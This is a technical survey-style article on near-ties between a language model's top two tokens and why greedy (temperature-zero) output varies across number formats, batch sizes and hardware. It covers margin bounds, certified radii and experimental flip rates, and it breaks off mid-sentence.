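# Near-ties between tokens and the fragility of greedy language model output

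## How greedy decoding picks each token, and what a near-tie is

A large language model produces text in tokens, each a word or part of a word. At every step, the model computes a score for each token in its vocabulary. The simplest rule for choosing a token is greedy decoding, which always outputs the one with the highest score. This rule involves no randomness, yet the same model and prompt often produce different text on different runs. This can happen when there is a near-tie, a step at which the two best tokens have almost the same score. A very small change in the computation can then reverse their order, and the text after that point may differ.

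Near-ties matter when people rely on a model producing the same output each time. An evaluator may score a model on a single greedy run and assume that a colleague with different hardware would get the same score. An auditor may need to reproduce a logged output exactly.

### From scores to text

The last layer of the model computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. Only the differences between the logits at one step affect the outcome. The vocabulary has about 32,000 to 152,000 tokens in the models that Du, Khan and colleagues (2026) consider in *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*. The layer multiplies a long list of numbers, which represents the text so far, by a matrix of weights, so each logit is a sum of many products, often thousands.

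A function called softmax converts the logits into probabilities. It takes the exponential of each logit z and divides by the total over the whole vocabulary:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

*Stochastic CHAOS* (Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of the unfinished sentence "The recipe calls for sugar, flour, and". Suppose, using numbers invented for easy arithmetic, that "eggs" has a logit of 12.50, "butter" 12.40 and "milk" 9.00, and that every other token scores too low to matter. Dividing the exponential of each logit by that of "eggs" gives 1, 0.905 and 0.030, which add up to 1.935. Dividing each of these by that total gives probabilities of about 52%, 47% and 2% (the sum exceeds 100% because of rounding). Greedy decoding outputs the most probable token, "eggs".

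The software then appends "eggs" to the text and feeds the longer text back into the model, which computes a fresh set of logits for the next position. This loop continues until the model outputs a token that marks the end, or until the text reaches a length limit. If x is the prompt, the token at step t is

yₜ = the token w with the largest p(w | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

Each token becomes part of the input for all later ones. If the model had picked "butter" instead, it would have computed every later logit from a different input.

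Columbia University's natural language processing course, *COMS 4705*, presents greedy decoding as a way to approximate the most probable complete output with little computation. Greedy decoding picks the most probable next token at each step and never checks whether the runner-up would have led to a more probable text overall. When two tokens are nearly tied, the choice between them is therefore weak evidence that the resulting text is more probable than the alternative.

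Users of commercial services usually encounter greedy decoding as "temperature zero". The software divides all logits by the temperature before applying softmax, so low temperatures concentrate probability on the leading token. Logits cannot be divided by zero, so a temperature of zero conventionally means choosing the token with the highest logit. This removes the random draw that chatbots normally use to vary their answers, but it has no effect on small differences in the logits.

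### The margin between the top two tokens

The margin at a step is the highest logit minus the second highest, so 12.50 − 12.40 = 0.10 in the example. Softmax divides both exponentials by the same total, which cancels in the ratio of the two probabilities:

p₁ / p₂ = exp(z₁ − z₂)

The margin therefore equals the natural logarithm of that ratio. Since exp(0.10) is about 1.105, "eggs" is about 10.5% more likely than "butter". *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (Felicio, 2026) defines the margin as a difference of log-probabilities, while Du and colleagues subtract logits. The two are equal in exact arithmetic.

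Some researchers instead report the gap in probability, which is about 5 percentage points in the recipe example (52% against 47%). This is easier to picture but can mislead. Disturbances act on logits, so the margin is a better guide to how easily the order could reverse. For example, if the model spreads its probability over hundreds of tokens, with 2% on the leader and 1% on the runner-up, the probability gap is only 1 point, but the margin is the logarithm of 2, or about 0.69, almost seven times as large as in the recipe example.

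A near-tie is a step whose margin is small enough for the disturbance under discussion to overcome, so there is no fixed threshold. A margin of 0.10 may be safe when the only change is slightly different rounding in a precise number format, but unsafe when someone rewrites the prompt.

### Number formats and exact ties

Computers store logits with a limited number of significant digits. The formats that recur in the evidence are FP32, which uses 32 bits per number, and FP16 and BF16, which use 16. Using 16 bits halves the memory and speeds up the computation. BF16 gives more of its bits to range than FP16 does, so it can hold numbers up to about 3.4 × 10³⁸, compared with 65,504 for FP16, but the steps between its numbers are coarser.

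| Format | Significant binary digits | Step between 8 and 16 | Step between 16 and 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 8 | 0.0625 | 0.125 |
| FP16 | 11 | 0.0078 | 0.0156 |
| FP32 | 24 | 0.00000095 | 0.0000019 |

BF16 values are spaced widely enough that rounding can turn a small gap between logits of ordinary size into an exact tie. Suppose exact arithmetic would give the two leading tokens logits of 12.45 and 12.42. The nearest BF16 values are 12.375, 12.4375 and 12.5, so both logits round to 12.4375 and the 0.03 margin disappears. FP16 would keep them apart, at about 12.453 and 12.422.

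Rounding can also widen a margin. In the recipe example, BF16 represents 12.50 exactly but rounds 12.40 down to 12.375, so the margin grows from 0.10 to 0.125. When both leading logits lie between 8 and 16, their margin in BF16 is a multiple of 0.0625. Exact ties are a practical concern in this format because the margin cannot take any value between zero and 0.0625.

The software has to break an exact tie by some rule. In PyTorch, a widely used library for running neural networks, the function that finds the largest entry in a list returns the first one if several are equal, according to the *torch.argmax* reference page. It therefore picks the token with the lower number in the vocabulary, and this number has nothing to do with which word suits the sentence. The same tie always gives the same token, but if a change in the arithmetic raises the other token's score by a single step, the function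 picks that token instead.

### Why the same prompt can yield different logits

Outputs vary because the order of additions can change, and with rounded numbers the order affects the total. If a computer performed the same operations in the same order, it would round the same way each time, so rounding alone would not make outputs vary.

In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) use the numbers 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1.0 to show that a BF16 sum can depend on the order of addition. Between 1 and 2, neighbouring BF16 values are about 0.0078 apart. Adding 0.0016 to 1.0 gives 1.0 after rounding, because 0.0016 is less than half that gap. Adding 0.0027 leaves the total at 1.0 for the same reason. If the two small numbers are added first, they make 0.0043, which is more than half the gap, so adding 1.0 gives about 1.0078. In FP32 both orders give the same total for these three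 numbers, although Yuan and colleagues also give a sum whose last binary digit depends on the order even in FP32.

In practice, the long sums inside a model are somewhat better protected than this. Hardware typically keeps the running total in FP32 and rounds to 16 bits at the end, according to PyTorch's *Numerical accuracy* (2021), a technical note for users of the library. But the final rounding can still magnify a small discrepancy. If one order of additions gives a logit of 12.4687 and another gives 12.4688, the two totals fall on either side of 12.46875, the halfway point between two neighboring BF16 values. One rounds down to 12.4375 and the other up to 12.5, so a difference of 0.0001 becomes a difference of 0.0625. Similar rounding occurs in every layer, and each layer works on the rounded output of the layer before it.

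The order of additions changes mostly because of how programs multiply matrices on a graphics processor (GPU). These programs split long sums into pieces and then add up the pieces, using whichever split is fastest for the size of the matrices. A server normally processes requests from several users together, in a batch, so the size of the matrices depends on how many other requests arrive at the same moment. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* identifies this as the main reason hosted models give varying output at temperature zero. The number of requests changes the order of additions, which changes the last digits of the results, but no text leaks from one user's request into another's. The *Frequently Asked Questions* page for vLLM, a serving program, also warns that batching can shift the logits slightly between runs.

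A common alternative explanation is that the parallel parts of a GPU finish in an unpredictable order. Yuan and colleagues refer to this kind of thread scheduling, as do Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) in *Beyond Reproducibility*. Thinking Machines Lab disputes this explanation for ordinary text generation, arguing that running the same matrix multiplication repeatedly on the same data returns identical bits. That is a strong argument, and it means that the rounding errors repeat exactly if the shape of the computation, the machine and the software all stay the same.

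A single user on a private machine can still change the shape accidentally, for instance by padding a prompt to a round length. Hardware and software also matter. PyTorch's developers do not promise bit-identical results across releases or platforms, or between a GPU and a CPU.

### Changes to the arithmetic, the prompt and the weights

A perturbation is any change that moves the logits. The rounding differences described above perturb the arithmetic. The prompt and the model stay the same, so exact computation would give the same logits. Rewording a question, or adding a space to it, perturbs the prompt. Compressing a model to save memory, or replacing it with a newer version, perturbs its weights, which are the numbers it learned in training. When a perturbation changes which token ranks first, or which answer option ranks first in a multiple-choice question, the change is called a flip.

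These perturbations differ greatly in size. Arithmetic noise is usually small. For one small model in BF16, *Vega-Fafnir* (Khan and R, 2026) estimated that the noise could reduce the leading token's margin over a rival by at most 0.375 at 99% of positions. The effect of rewording a prompt has no comparable limit, because the model receives a different input and would produce different logits even with exact arithmetic. Among changes to the weights, storing each weight in 8 bits instead of 16 may disturb the logits only a little, but storing it in 2 bits distorts them badly, and a new release may come from a separate training run. A margin that protects against rounding may therefore be a poor guide to what will happen after an upgrade.

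Users cannot always tell which perturbation they face. Joshi and colleagues point out that a provider may change a model's weights but keep its name, and the user sees only that the output is different.

### What "reproducible" can mean, and how to measure it

People who ask for reproducible output may want the same tokens, the same answer, or the same distribution of answers. An auditor replaying a log needs the same tokens. Someone using a model to solve arithmetic problems may care only that the final number matches. A researcher who runs a model many times with random sampling expects individual outputs to vary but needs their frequencies to hold steady, so if 70% of the answers were correct last week, about 70% should be correct today.

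Joshi and colleagues similarly distinguish bitwise, semantic and distributional stability. Their bitwise standard is stricter than identical tokens, since it also covers the numbers computed along the way. Two runs can differ in thousands of low-order digits and still produce the same text, as long as no flip occurs. Researchers also disagree about which aim deserves priority. Thinking Machines Lab treats varying output at temperature zero as a defect that engineers can and should remove. Joshi and colleagues reply that a language model represents a distribution over texts, and that insisting on one canonical output hides the model's uncertainty. The two positions conflict less than the two groups suggest, because a laboratory can fix the arithmetic and still sample many outputs.

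The usual measure of whether two runs produce identical tokens is exact agreement, the share of prompts for which their whole token sequences match. When two outputs differ, the first divergence is the first position where their tokens don't match, which Yuan and colleagues call the divergence index. After that position the two runs no longer share the same input, so later differences may be consequences of the first flip rather than new flips. For tasks with a definite solution, Du and colleagues also report how often the final answers match, which can happen even when the reasoning differs.

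The flip rate is the share of decisions that a perturbation changes. To measure it token by token, researchers commonly use teacher forcing: they feed the same fixed text to both versions of the model and compare the top-scoring token at each position, so that one flip cannot affect the next comparison. Over T positions,

flip rate = (number of positions where the top tokens differ) / T

In multiple-choice tests the decisions are whole questions, so a flip rate of 5% there means something quite different from 5% of tokens.

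Exact agreement can be poor even when the flip rate per token is low, because a long output has many chances for a flip. If each token had an independent 1% chance of flipping, only about 28% of outputs would be unchanged after 128 tokens. With a 0.1% chance, about 88% would be unchanged after 128 tokens, but only 37% after 1,000. Real flips are not independent, since they are concentrated at steps with small margins, but longer outputs are still more likely to contain one. Exact agreement figures are therefore hard to compare unless the outputs have similar lengths.

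## Theory: when a small disturbance changes the chosen token

Greedy decoding picks the token with the highest score, so a disturbance can affect the choice only by changing the differences between scores. One line of algebra gives the exact condition for another token to overtake the top one. It is much harder to predict, without running the model again, whether a particular change to the arithmetic, the prompt or the weights will meet that condition.

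### The exact condition for a flip

Call the leading token a and any rival v, with logits zₐ and zᵥ. A disturbance adds dₐ to the first logit and dᵥ to the second, and either number may be negative. The rival ends up ahead when

zᵥ + dᵥ > zₐ + dₐ

which rearranges to

dᵥ − dₐ > zₐ − zᵥ

The left side is the rival's gain on the top token, and the right side is the original gap between them. The top token therefore loses first place if and only if some rival gains on it by more than the original gap between them. Du and colleagues state this as a proposition, assuming that no two tokens tie exactly for first place before or after the disturbance. The software's tie-breaking rule decides any such tie.

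In the recipe example, "eggs" has a logit of 12.50, "butter" 12.40 and "milk" 9.00. "Butter" has to gain more than 0.10 on "eggs" to be chosen, and "milk" has to gain more than 3.50. The table shows how five invented disturbances change these logits.

| Change to "eggs" | Change to "butter" | Change to "milk" | Gain of "butter" on "eggs" | New leader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +5.00 | +5.00 | +5.00 | 0 | "eggs" |
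| −0.04 | +0.04 | +0.04 | 0.08 | "eggs" |
| −0.06 | +0.06 | 0 | 0.12 | "butter" |
| +0.30 | +0.35 | −0.20 | 0.05 | "eggs" |
| 0 | 0 | +3.60 | 0 | "milk" |

Adding 5.00 to every logit doesn't change the chosen token, because the differences between logits stay the same. The softmax probabilities don't change either, because the common factor exp(5) cancels. Changes of only 0.06 switch the choice to "butter", while the larger changes in the fourth row leave "eggs" with the highest logit.

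### The half-margin bound

The exact condition requires the change in every logit, which nobody knows before running the disturbed model. Often the most that an engineer can estimate is a limit on how far any logit moves. Suppose that every logit moves by less than half the margin m. Then a rival's gain on the leader satisfies

dᵥ − dₐ ≤ |dᵥ| + |dₐ| < m/2 + m/2 = m

The chosen token leads every rival by at least m, so none can overtake it if every logit moves by less than m/2. In the recipe example, "eggs" remains the chosen token as long as no logit moves by 0.05 or more. We can't raise this limit without knowing more about the disturbance, because if "eggs" falls by exactly 0.05 and "butter" rises by exactly 0.05, they tie at 12.45.

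Changes smaller than the bound cannot cause a flip, but larger ones do not always cause one. For example, shifting every logit by 5.00 exceeds the limit a hundredfold and has no effect on the chosen token. A lemma in *Behavioral Consistency in Machine Learning* (2026) handles this case by using the range of the changes, meaning the largest change minus the smallest. The greedy token is stable if the margin exceeds that range. A common shift has a range of zero, so the lemma rules out a flip. It still cannot rule out a flip in the fourth row of the table, where the range is 0.55 mostly because the logit of "milk" falls, which does not affect the result.

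This last problem is serious with a real vocabulary, because a limit on the largest change has to cover tens of thousands of tokens, nearly all of them irrelevant to the decision. Du and colleagues compared the BF16 and FP16 logits of TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. The root-mean-square change was about 0.026 per logit. If changes of that size were independent, the gap between two tokens would typically move by √2 times as much, or about 0.037. The largest change in the vocabulary is much bigger, but it rarely falls on one of the two leading tokens. A threshold that covered it would be safe but would flag many steps where the chosen token would not change.

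Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, built the half-margin rule into training. They penalized a model for margins smaller than twice the noise level they measured when the batch size changed. The trained model had fewer flips, but they were not ruled out, because the noise level was a quantile that some disturbances exceeded and a penalty only discourages small margins.

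Similar bounds exist for people who know only how far the probabilities moved. Total variation is half the sum of the absolute differences between two probability distributions. A rival can overtake the top token only if the probability the top token loses and the probability the rival gains add up to at least the original gap between them. Neither amount can exceed the total variation, so, as Felicio proves, a flip requires a total variation of at least half that gap. In the recipe example, the gap is 0.049, so a total variation below 0.024 rules out a flip.

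Reports on compressed models more often give the KL divergence, an average log-ratio between the two distributions. *When Is a Draft Accepted?* (2026), a study of speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts tokens for a larger one to check, derives that the top token stays on top if its lead in probability exceeds √(2 × KL). For "eggs", this holds at any KL divergence below about 0.0012. The limit is nearly exact here, since splitting the combined probability of "eggs" and "butter" equally between them produces a tie at a KL divergence of 0.00123. These guarantees apply to one step at a time, so an average over thousands of tokens does not show which steps stayed below the limit.

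### From the logits back to the input

For changes to the input, the half-margin bound is useful only when combined with a limit on how strongly the logits respond. A Lipschitz constant is such a limit. A function has Lipschitz constant L if moving its input by any distance ε moves its output by at most L × ε.

Suppose the distances are ordinary Euclidean lengths. For a given length of the change in the logits, the gap between two of them shrinks most when one falls and the other rises by the same amount. If "eggs" falls by 0.05 and "butter" rises by 0.05, the change has length √(0.05² + 0.05²) = 0.0707, and the gap shrinks by 0.10, which is √2 times that length. An input change of length ε can therefore reduce the margin by at most √2 × L × ε, and no flip can occur within the radius

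r = m / (√2 × L)

With a margin of 0.10 and a Lipschitz constant of 2, the radius is about 0.035. Researchers call this a certified radius because it covers every change of that size, including untested ones. It guarantees only that the decision is stable, so a wrong answer can also have a large certified radius.

This method comes from research on image classifiers. In the 2010s, researchers found that changes to an image too small for people to see could change a classifier's answer. Defenses that worked against known attacks kept failing against new ones, so researchers sought proofs that no sufficiently small change could alter the answer. Hein and Andriushchenko (2017), in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*, gave the first guarantees specific to each input. For each rival class, they divide the gap by the steepest slope of the difference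 between the two scores within a neighborhood of the input. The smallest result over all rivals is the radius, provided that it does not extend beyond that neighborhood.

Their bound is exact for a linear classifier, which computes each score by multiplying the input by a fixed list of weights w. In that case

r = the smallest value of (zₐ − zᵥ) / ‖wₐ − wᵥ‖ over all rivals v

where the denominator is the length of the difference between two lists of weights. The last layer of a language model has this form, so the formula gives the exact distance by which the layer's input must move to produce a tie. It also shows that the runner-up need not be the easiest rival to promote. Suppose that the weights for "eggs" and "butter" differ by a length of 0.5, which gives a distance of 0.10 / 0.5 = 0.20. A third token that trails by 0.15, but whose weights differ from those of "eggs" by 1.5, is only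 0.10 away.

The slope is much harder to bound for the layers before the last one. Hein and Andriushchenko derived a formula for networks with one hidden layer and noted that the computation grows rapidly with more layers. In *Lipschitz-Margin Training*, Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018) handled deeper networks by bounding each layer separately and multiplying the bounds. If one layer can at most double a disturbance and the next can at most triple it, the two together can multiply it by at most six. This method takes little computation, but it assumes that the worst case for each layer happens at the same time. On an ordinary image network, the constant they computed was about 40 times as large as the steepest slope they could find. Combined with two smaller sources of slack, this made the certified radius roughly 80 times smaller than the smallest harmful change they found with their attack.

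Researchers responded by designing networks to have small Lipschitz constants. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) compare such a network with a standard one on the same image in *Lipschitz Thinking*. The standard network's margin was 10.2, but it fell to zero within a distance of about 0.07. The constrained network had a certified radius of about 0.24. They point out that a large margin is evidence of robustness only if the Lipschitz constant is known and small.

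These proofs assume exact arithmetic, but the programs that compute the certificates round their numbers. Brau and colleagues describe a demonstration in which a flawed program certified 98.42% of the test images in a set of handwritten digits, although attacks within the certified radius succeeded on an even larger share.

### Why the radius is of little use for language models

Nearly all large language models are transformers, which use attention to combine information from different tokens. An attention layer multiplies the tokens' internal representations with one another to obtain scores, then uses the scores as weights in an average of those representations. A change in the input therefore alters both the weights and the values being averaged. The effect of a change of a given size can grow without limit as the representations get larger, so a standard attention layer has no finite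 Lipschitz constant over all inputs.

This alone does not rule out a certificate. *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) notes that a model receives only a finite set of possible inputs, so their size is bounded in practice. Attention has a finite constant within a bounded region. But *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), a review, reports that the known bounds grow with the size of the inputs and the length of the text. In the layer-by-layer proof for a transformer in *Semantic Smoothing for Language Models via Distribution Estimation and Embeddings* (2026), attention's constant grows with the square root of the number of tokens. Going from 100 to 10,000 tokens could therefore multiply the bound for one layer by 10, and the bound for 32 layers by up to 10³².

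In *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) measured how much performance a transformer loses when its Lipschitz constant is kept small. They modified the attention mechanism and limited the weights throughout training. A transformer with 145 million parameters and a bound below 10 predicted the next token of internet text correctly 21% of the time, compared with 39.4% for an unconstrained model. To match 39.4%, they had to let the bound rise to 10²⁶⁴. Dividing a margin of 0.10 by this bound gives a radius of about 10⁻²⁶⁵, far below the smallest positive number FP32 can hold, which is roughly 10⁻⁴⁵.

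The model with the 10²⁶⁴ bound may be far less sensitive than the bound allows. On a batch of 393,000 tokens, its largest internal value was 160, against 148,480 in the unconstrained model. Newhouse and colleagues conclude that their model operates far from the worst case. The bound is so large because it multiplies worst cases over many layers, and tightening a single component helps only a little. For example, *Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz* (2025) proves that the output of softmax moves at most half as far as its input. Halving one factor in each of 32 layers would divide the bound by at most about 4 billion, which is negligible beside 10²⁶⁴.

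Other researchers obtain usable numbers by proving narrower results. *Bounds of Chain-of-Thought Robustness* (2025) derives a radius for a simplified, linear form of attention, and this radius shrinks as the inputs get larger. *WARP* (2026) certifies a radius around the representation inside a transformer, so the proof only has to cover the few operations between that point and the output. The certificate applies to disturbances that arise at that point and does not establish which changes to the text are safe. *LipNeXt* (2026) extends certified image classification to networks with about a billion parameters, so size alone is not the obstacle. It mixes information across the image by shifting it in a fixed pattern, which avoids the products that make attention hard to bound. According to Brau and colleagues, nobody has certified a transformer at radii comparable to those of convolutional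 networks, an older design common in image recognition.

An image can change by an arbitrarily small amount, but the smallest possible edit to a prompt replaces, adds or removes a whole token. This moves the model's input by a fixed distance, which may be large. If the certified radius is smaller than the distance to the nearest different prompt, the certificate covers only the original prompt, not any rewording of it.

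*Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher, 2025) instead counts edits, and bounds how much a classifier's output can change with each character inserted, deleted or substituted. On a set of news articles, the method could verify that the classifier would stay correct after any one edit for 38.80% of items, but after any two edits for only 13.93%. The classifiers were small convolutional networks, and a paraphrase usually involves dozens of edits.

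*CluCERT* (2025) certifies language models against a limited number of changed words through smoothing, which takes a vote over many randomly altered copies of the input. The method can treat the model as a black box, so it also works for models with attention. However, the guarantee holds only with high probability, and it covers the result of the vote, not the token that greedy decoding would produce in a single run.

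The practical alternative is to measure the slope at the actual input and assume that it stays the same nearby. This first-order approximation, which researchers also apply to reworded prompts, gives a prediction without a guarantee. *What Simple Readouts Miss in Continuous Language Diffusion* (Du and Ma, 2026) similarly computes a supposedly safe radius for models that generate text from continuous representations, but some decisions changed inside it.

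More basically, certificates are a poor guide to everyday reproducibility because they protect against an adversary who searches for the most damaging direction, and rounding errors are not chosen this way. Brau and colleagues note that harmful changes are easy to compute but rarely occur by chance unless they are large. An engineer who wants to know how many tokens will flip after an update needs an estimate of typical behavior.

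### How many tokens will flip

It follows from the half-margin bound, without any experiment, that tiny disturbances flip only near-ties. If no logit moves by more than 0.01, then no step with a margin above 0.02 can flip, whatever the model or the text. Finding that flips cluster at small margins therefore shows mainly that the disturbances were small. The number of flips depends on how large disturbances are in practice and how often models produce near-ties, and both must be measured.

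Near-ties can be rare overall but common in a particular kind of text. *Behavioral Consistency in Machine Learning* describes a kernel (a program that carries out one operation on a GPU) that agreed with the reference version on more than 98% of prompts but changed the greedy token more than 20% of the time in one subset of them. Both figures can be true because, by the half-margin logic, a small change in the logits can change the token when the margin is small.

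Felicio combines the two unknowns in one formula. The first is the density of margins at zero, written ρ(0). It measures how many steps lie close to a tie, per unit of margin. Margins are differences of natural logarithms, so the unit is the nat. If ρ(0) is 0.04 per nat, about 0.04 × 0.1 = 0.4% of steps have a margin below 0.1. The second unknown is the mean absolute shift in the margin, written E|Δg|, where Δg is the change in the gap between the top two tokens. The formula is

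flip rate ≈ ½ × ρ(0) × E|Δg|

To see where the formula comes from, suppose a disturbance shrinks every margin by 0.2. The steps with margins below 0.2 flip, and they make up 0.04 × 0.2 = 0.8% of all steps. If the disturbance widens every margin by 0.2, nothing flips. If half of the shifts shrink margins and half widen them, 0.4% of tokens flip. Shifts of different sizes contribute in proportion to their size, so the formula uses only their average size.

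This derivation rests on several assumptions:

- Shifts toward a tie are as common and as large as shifts away from it. If every shift in the example went toward a tie, the flip rate would double to 0.8%.
- The size of the shift does not depend on the margin. If a model's logits are less stable at exactly the steps where it is undecided, the formula gives too low a number.
- The shifts are small enough that the density of margins is roughly constant over their range. A mean shift of 5 nats would reach steps whose density may be nothing like 0.04.
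- The runner-up is the token that overtakes the leader.

The first assumption held closely in Felicio's data. Across 372 compressed or otherwise altered copies of models, the median share of shifts at steps with small margins that went toward a tie was 50.4%. When averaged by type of text, the formula's predictions were within about 10% of the measured flip rates.

The same result follows from a standard noise model in which every logit receives independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. The gap between two tokens then has noise with standard deviation σ√2. Felicio proves that, under this model, the chance of a given rival overtaking depends on its gap divided by σ√2. With σ = 0.05, "butter" has about an 8% chance of passing "eggs", and "milk" has practically none. Adding up this chance over all margins, at a constant density, gives a flip rate of ρ(0) × σ/√π. The mean absolute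 shift is 2σ/√π, and multiplying half of that by ρ(0) gives the same rate.

Exact ties need separate treatment because even the smallest disturbance can reverse them. In BF16, Felicio found that the top two tokens tied exactly at a median of 1.16% of greedy steps, with a range from 0.15% to 6.21% across models and texts. If a disturbance reversed half the ties at the median rate, ties alone would flip 0.58% of tokens, more than the 0.4% in the worked example. Felicio therefore excludes ties from ρ(0) and recomputes the last layer in FP32 before measuring it. BF16 has no margins between zero and the first step of the number format, so estimating the density there produced impossible negative values for 50 of 54 combinations of model and text.

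### What the margin leaves out

A model can have larger margins than another without its decisions being any safer. If every logit in the recipe example is multiplied by 8, "eggs" has 100, "butter" 99.2 and "milk" 72, and the margin grows from 0.10 to 0.80. The probability of "eggs" rises from 52% to 69%, so the model appears more confident. But the order of the tokens stays the same for every input, and a disturbance that arises before the multiplication has the same effect on that order, because it is also multiplied by 8. The Lipschitz constant becomes 8 times as large too, so the certified radius, which depends on the ratio of the margin to that constant, does not change.

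Multiplying the logits by 8 also multiplies the step between neighboring BF16 numbers by 8, from 0.0625 to 0.5, so rescaling does not protect against rounding. It would help only against a disturbance of fixed size added after the multiplication.

Lowering the temperature is a rescaling of this kind. Felicio notes that dividing the logits of both the original and the altered model by a temperature does not change any flip. Tokens that tie exactly still have equal probabilities at any temperature above zero.

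Margins from two models are therefore comparable only relative to the noise in each. The same applies to training that aims to widen margins, since it could do so just by inflating all the logits, without making the output more stable. The results of Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty suggest that their training did more than this. The remaining flips had a median gap of 0.125 in every version of the model they trained. If the training had only inflated the logits, the noise would have grown in proportion and flips would have appeared at larger gaps.

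The margin also describes only the top two tokens. Suppose "cream" has a logit of 12.38, just behind "butter". A disturbance that raises "cream" by 0.15 puts it first at 12.53, even if the gap between "eggs" and "butter" stays the same. The half-margin bound still holds, since every rival trails by at least the margin, but estimates of the chance of a change are too low if they use only the top two tokens. With independent Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 on each logit, a single rival 0.10 behind the leader has about an 8% chance of overtaking it. With ten rivals all 0.10 behind, the chance that at least one overtakes is about 34%, although the margin is still 0.10.

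This kind of crowding matters more as disturbances grow. For a third token to be chosen, both its score and the runner-up's must be close enough to the leader's for the noise to change their order, which is unlikely when the noise is very small. In Felicio's data, swaps between the top two tokens made up a median of 92% of flips under the mildest compression (a KL divergence below 0.05) and 87% when the range extended to 0.25.

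The direction of a disturbance matters more than its size. Raising both "eggs" and "butter" by 0.20 is a change of length 0.28, but it leaves their order the same. Lowering "eggs" by 0.06 and raising "butter" by 0.06 is a change of length 0.08, and it makes "butter" the chosen token. Rounding errors don't systematically favor one word over another, so it is reasonable to treat their direction as random. Rewording a prompt, however, often favors particular words. If someone adds that the recipe is for shortbread, which normally contains butter and no eggs, the change is likely to push toward "butter", and "eggs" may lose even if its lead was many times larger than 0.10.

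## Experiments with the prompt held fixed and the arithmetic changed

Researchers run the same model on the same prompts and change only how the computer does the calculation, such as the number format, GPU type or batch size. They then measure how far the arithmetic noise moves the logits and how often it changes the chosen token.

### How often the text changes

Yuan and colleagues tested four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on five sets of mathematics and programming problems. Two were reasoning models, which write out a long chain of working before they answer, and two were ordinary instruction-following models. They ran each model on each set under 12 configurations, covering every combination of GPU type (NVIDIA A100 or L40S), number of GPUs (two or four) and batch size (8, 16 or 32 prompts). They used greedy decoding throughout and repeated every configuration in BF16, FP16 and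 FP32. The table shows the results for one reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, on the 500 problems of the MATH500 benchmark.

| Format | Problems with differing outputs | Mean position of first divergence | Standard deviation of accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 99.6% | token 65 | 1.04 points |
| FP16 | 86.0% | token 395 | 1.12 points |
| FP32 | 5.8% | token 1,826 | 0.12 points |

The shares of differing outputs and the positions of first divergence come from the paper's appendix. For the same model and problems, the main text gives shares of "over 90%" for BF16 and 2.2% for FP32, but the contrast is large in both. A problem counts as differing if any of its 12 outputs differs from the others, which is a stricter test than comparing two runs. FP32 was also less effective on harder tasks. On the most difficult programming problems, 24% of one reasoning model's outputs and 30%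 of the other's still differed.

The paper's best-known result is a variation in accuracy of up to 9% for this model in BF16. This is the standard deviation across the 12 configurations on AIME'24, a mathematics contest with only 30 problems, so each problem is worth 3.3 percentage points. On the six configurations with A100 GPUs, the model solved between 11 and 16 problems in BF16 and 13 every time in FP32. On MATH500 the standard deviation was about 1 percentage point, even though nearly every output differed. The 9% figure is therefore a poor estimate of how much rounding changes accuracy in general, though it does show the risk of relying on a single run of a small test.

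Answer length also varied. On AIME'24 in BF16, the number of tokens the reasoning model generated for a given problem had an average standard deviation of about 9,200, compared with 211 for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Part of this difference comes from the length limits, which were 32,768 tokens for reasoning models and 2,048 for the others.

Thinking Machines Lab ran one prompt 1,000 times at temperature zero on vLLM and obtained 80 different completions. With replacement kernels that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 completions were identical. This is strong evidence that the batch-dependent order of additions caused the variation. As few as seven near-ties in each text could produce 80 versions, because seven successive splits between two tokens give up to 128. According to a passage that the software developer Willison (2025) quotes on his blog, the output of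 servers that run on CPUs or TPUs (Google's AI chips) varies for the same reason.

Du and colleagues instead changed the number format, comparing BF16 with FP16 on the same GPU, one prompt at a time, with outputs of up to 256 tokens. They tested six models on 100 problems from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions. The share of prompts whose outputs differed between formats ranged from 49% for Mistral-7B to 100% for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. Repeating a run in the same format gave identical bits, so the differences were not due to chance variation between runs.

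Changing the format changes the arithmetic and also rounds the stored weights slightly differently. To separate the two effects, Du and colleagues stored one copy of TinyLlama's weights in BF16 and another in FP16, but did all the calculations in FP32. The outputs matched on 88% of prompts, compared with 41% when the arithmetic also differed. Most of the divergence in this model therefore came from the arithmetic.

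The model with 100% divergence is weak evidence about near-ties. Half of its outputs had diverged by about the sixth token, and some of its internal values in FP16 became "not a number", the code computers use when a calculation has no valid result.

Longer answers did not diverge more often. When Du and colleagues allowed up to 1,024 tokens on 50 harder problems, 44% of TinyLlama's outputs matched, compared with 41% on GSM8K, although the answers were roughly three times as long. If every token had the same independent chance of diverging, tripling the length would have cut the agreement from 41% to about 7%. The problems were different and the sample was small, but the result suggests that near-ties are concentrated in the answers to certain prompts, and that those answers diverge early.

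### How far the scores move

Most flips cannot be predicted from the output text alone, so Fu and colleagues measured the token probabilities. They took ten questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and ran each one 50 times alongside other randomly chosen questions, in batches of 2 to 16. They tested four models with 8 to 12 billion parameters in BF16, on three NVIDIA GPUs and Huawei's Ascend 910. At each step they recorded the probabilities of the ten most probable tokens, stopping at the first divergence so that every run had the same preceding text.

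About 90% of these probabilities varied by less than 0.01 percentage points over the 50 runs, and roughly 1% varied by as much as 5 points. The variation was negligible for probabilities near 0 or 1 and much larger for those between about 0.2 and 0.8. The logits, however, varied by similar amounts across the whole range of probabilities.

Softmax explains the difference. With only two candidate tokens, the probability p of the first depends on the gap between their logits, and a small change in that gap changes p by about

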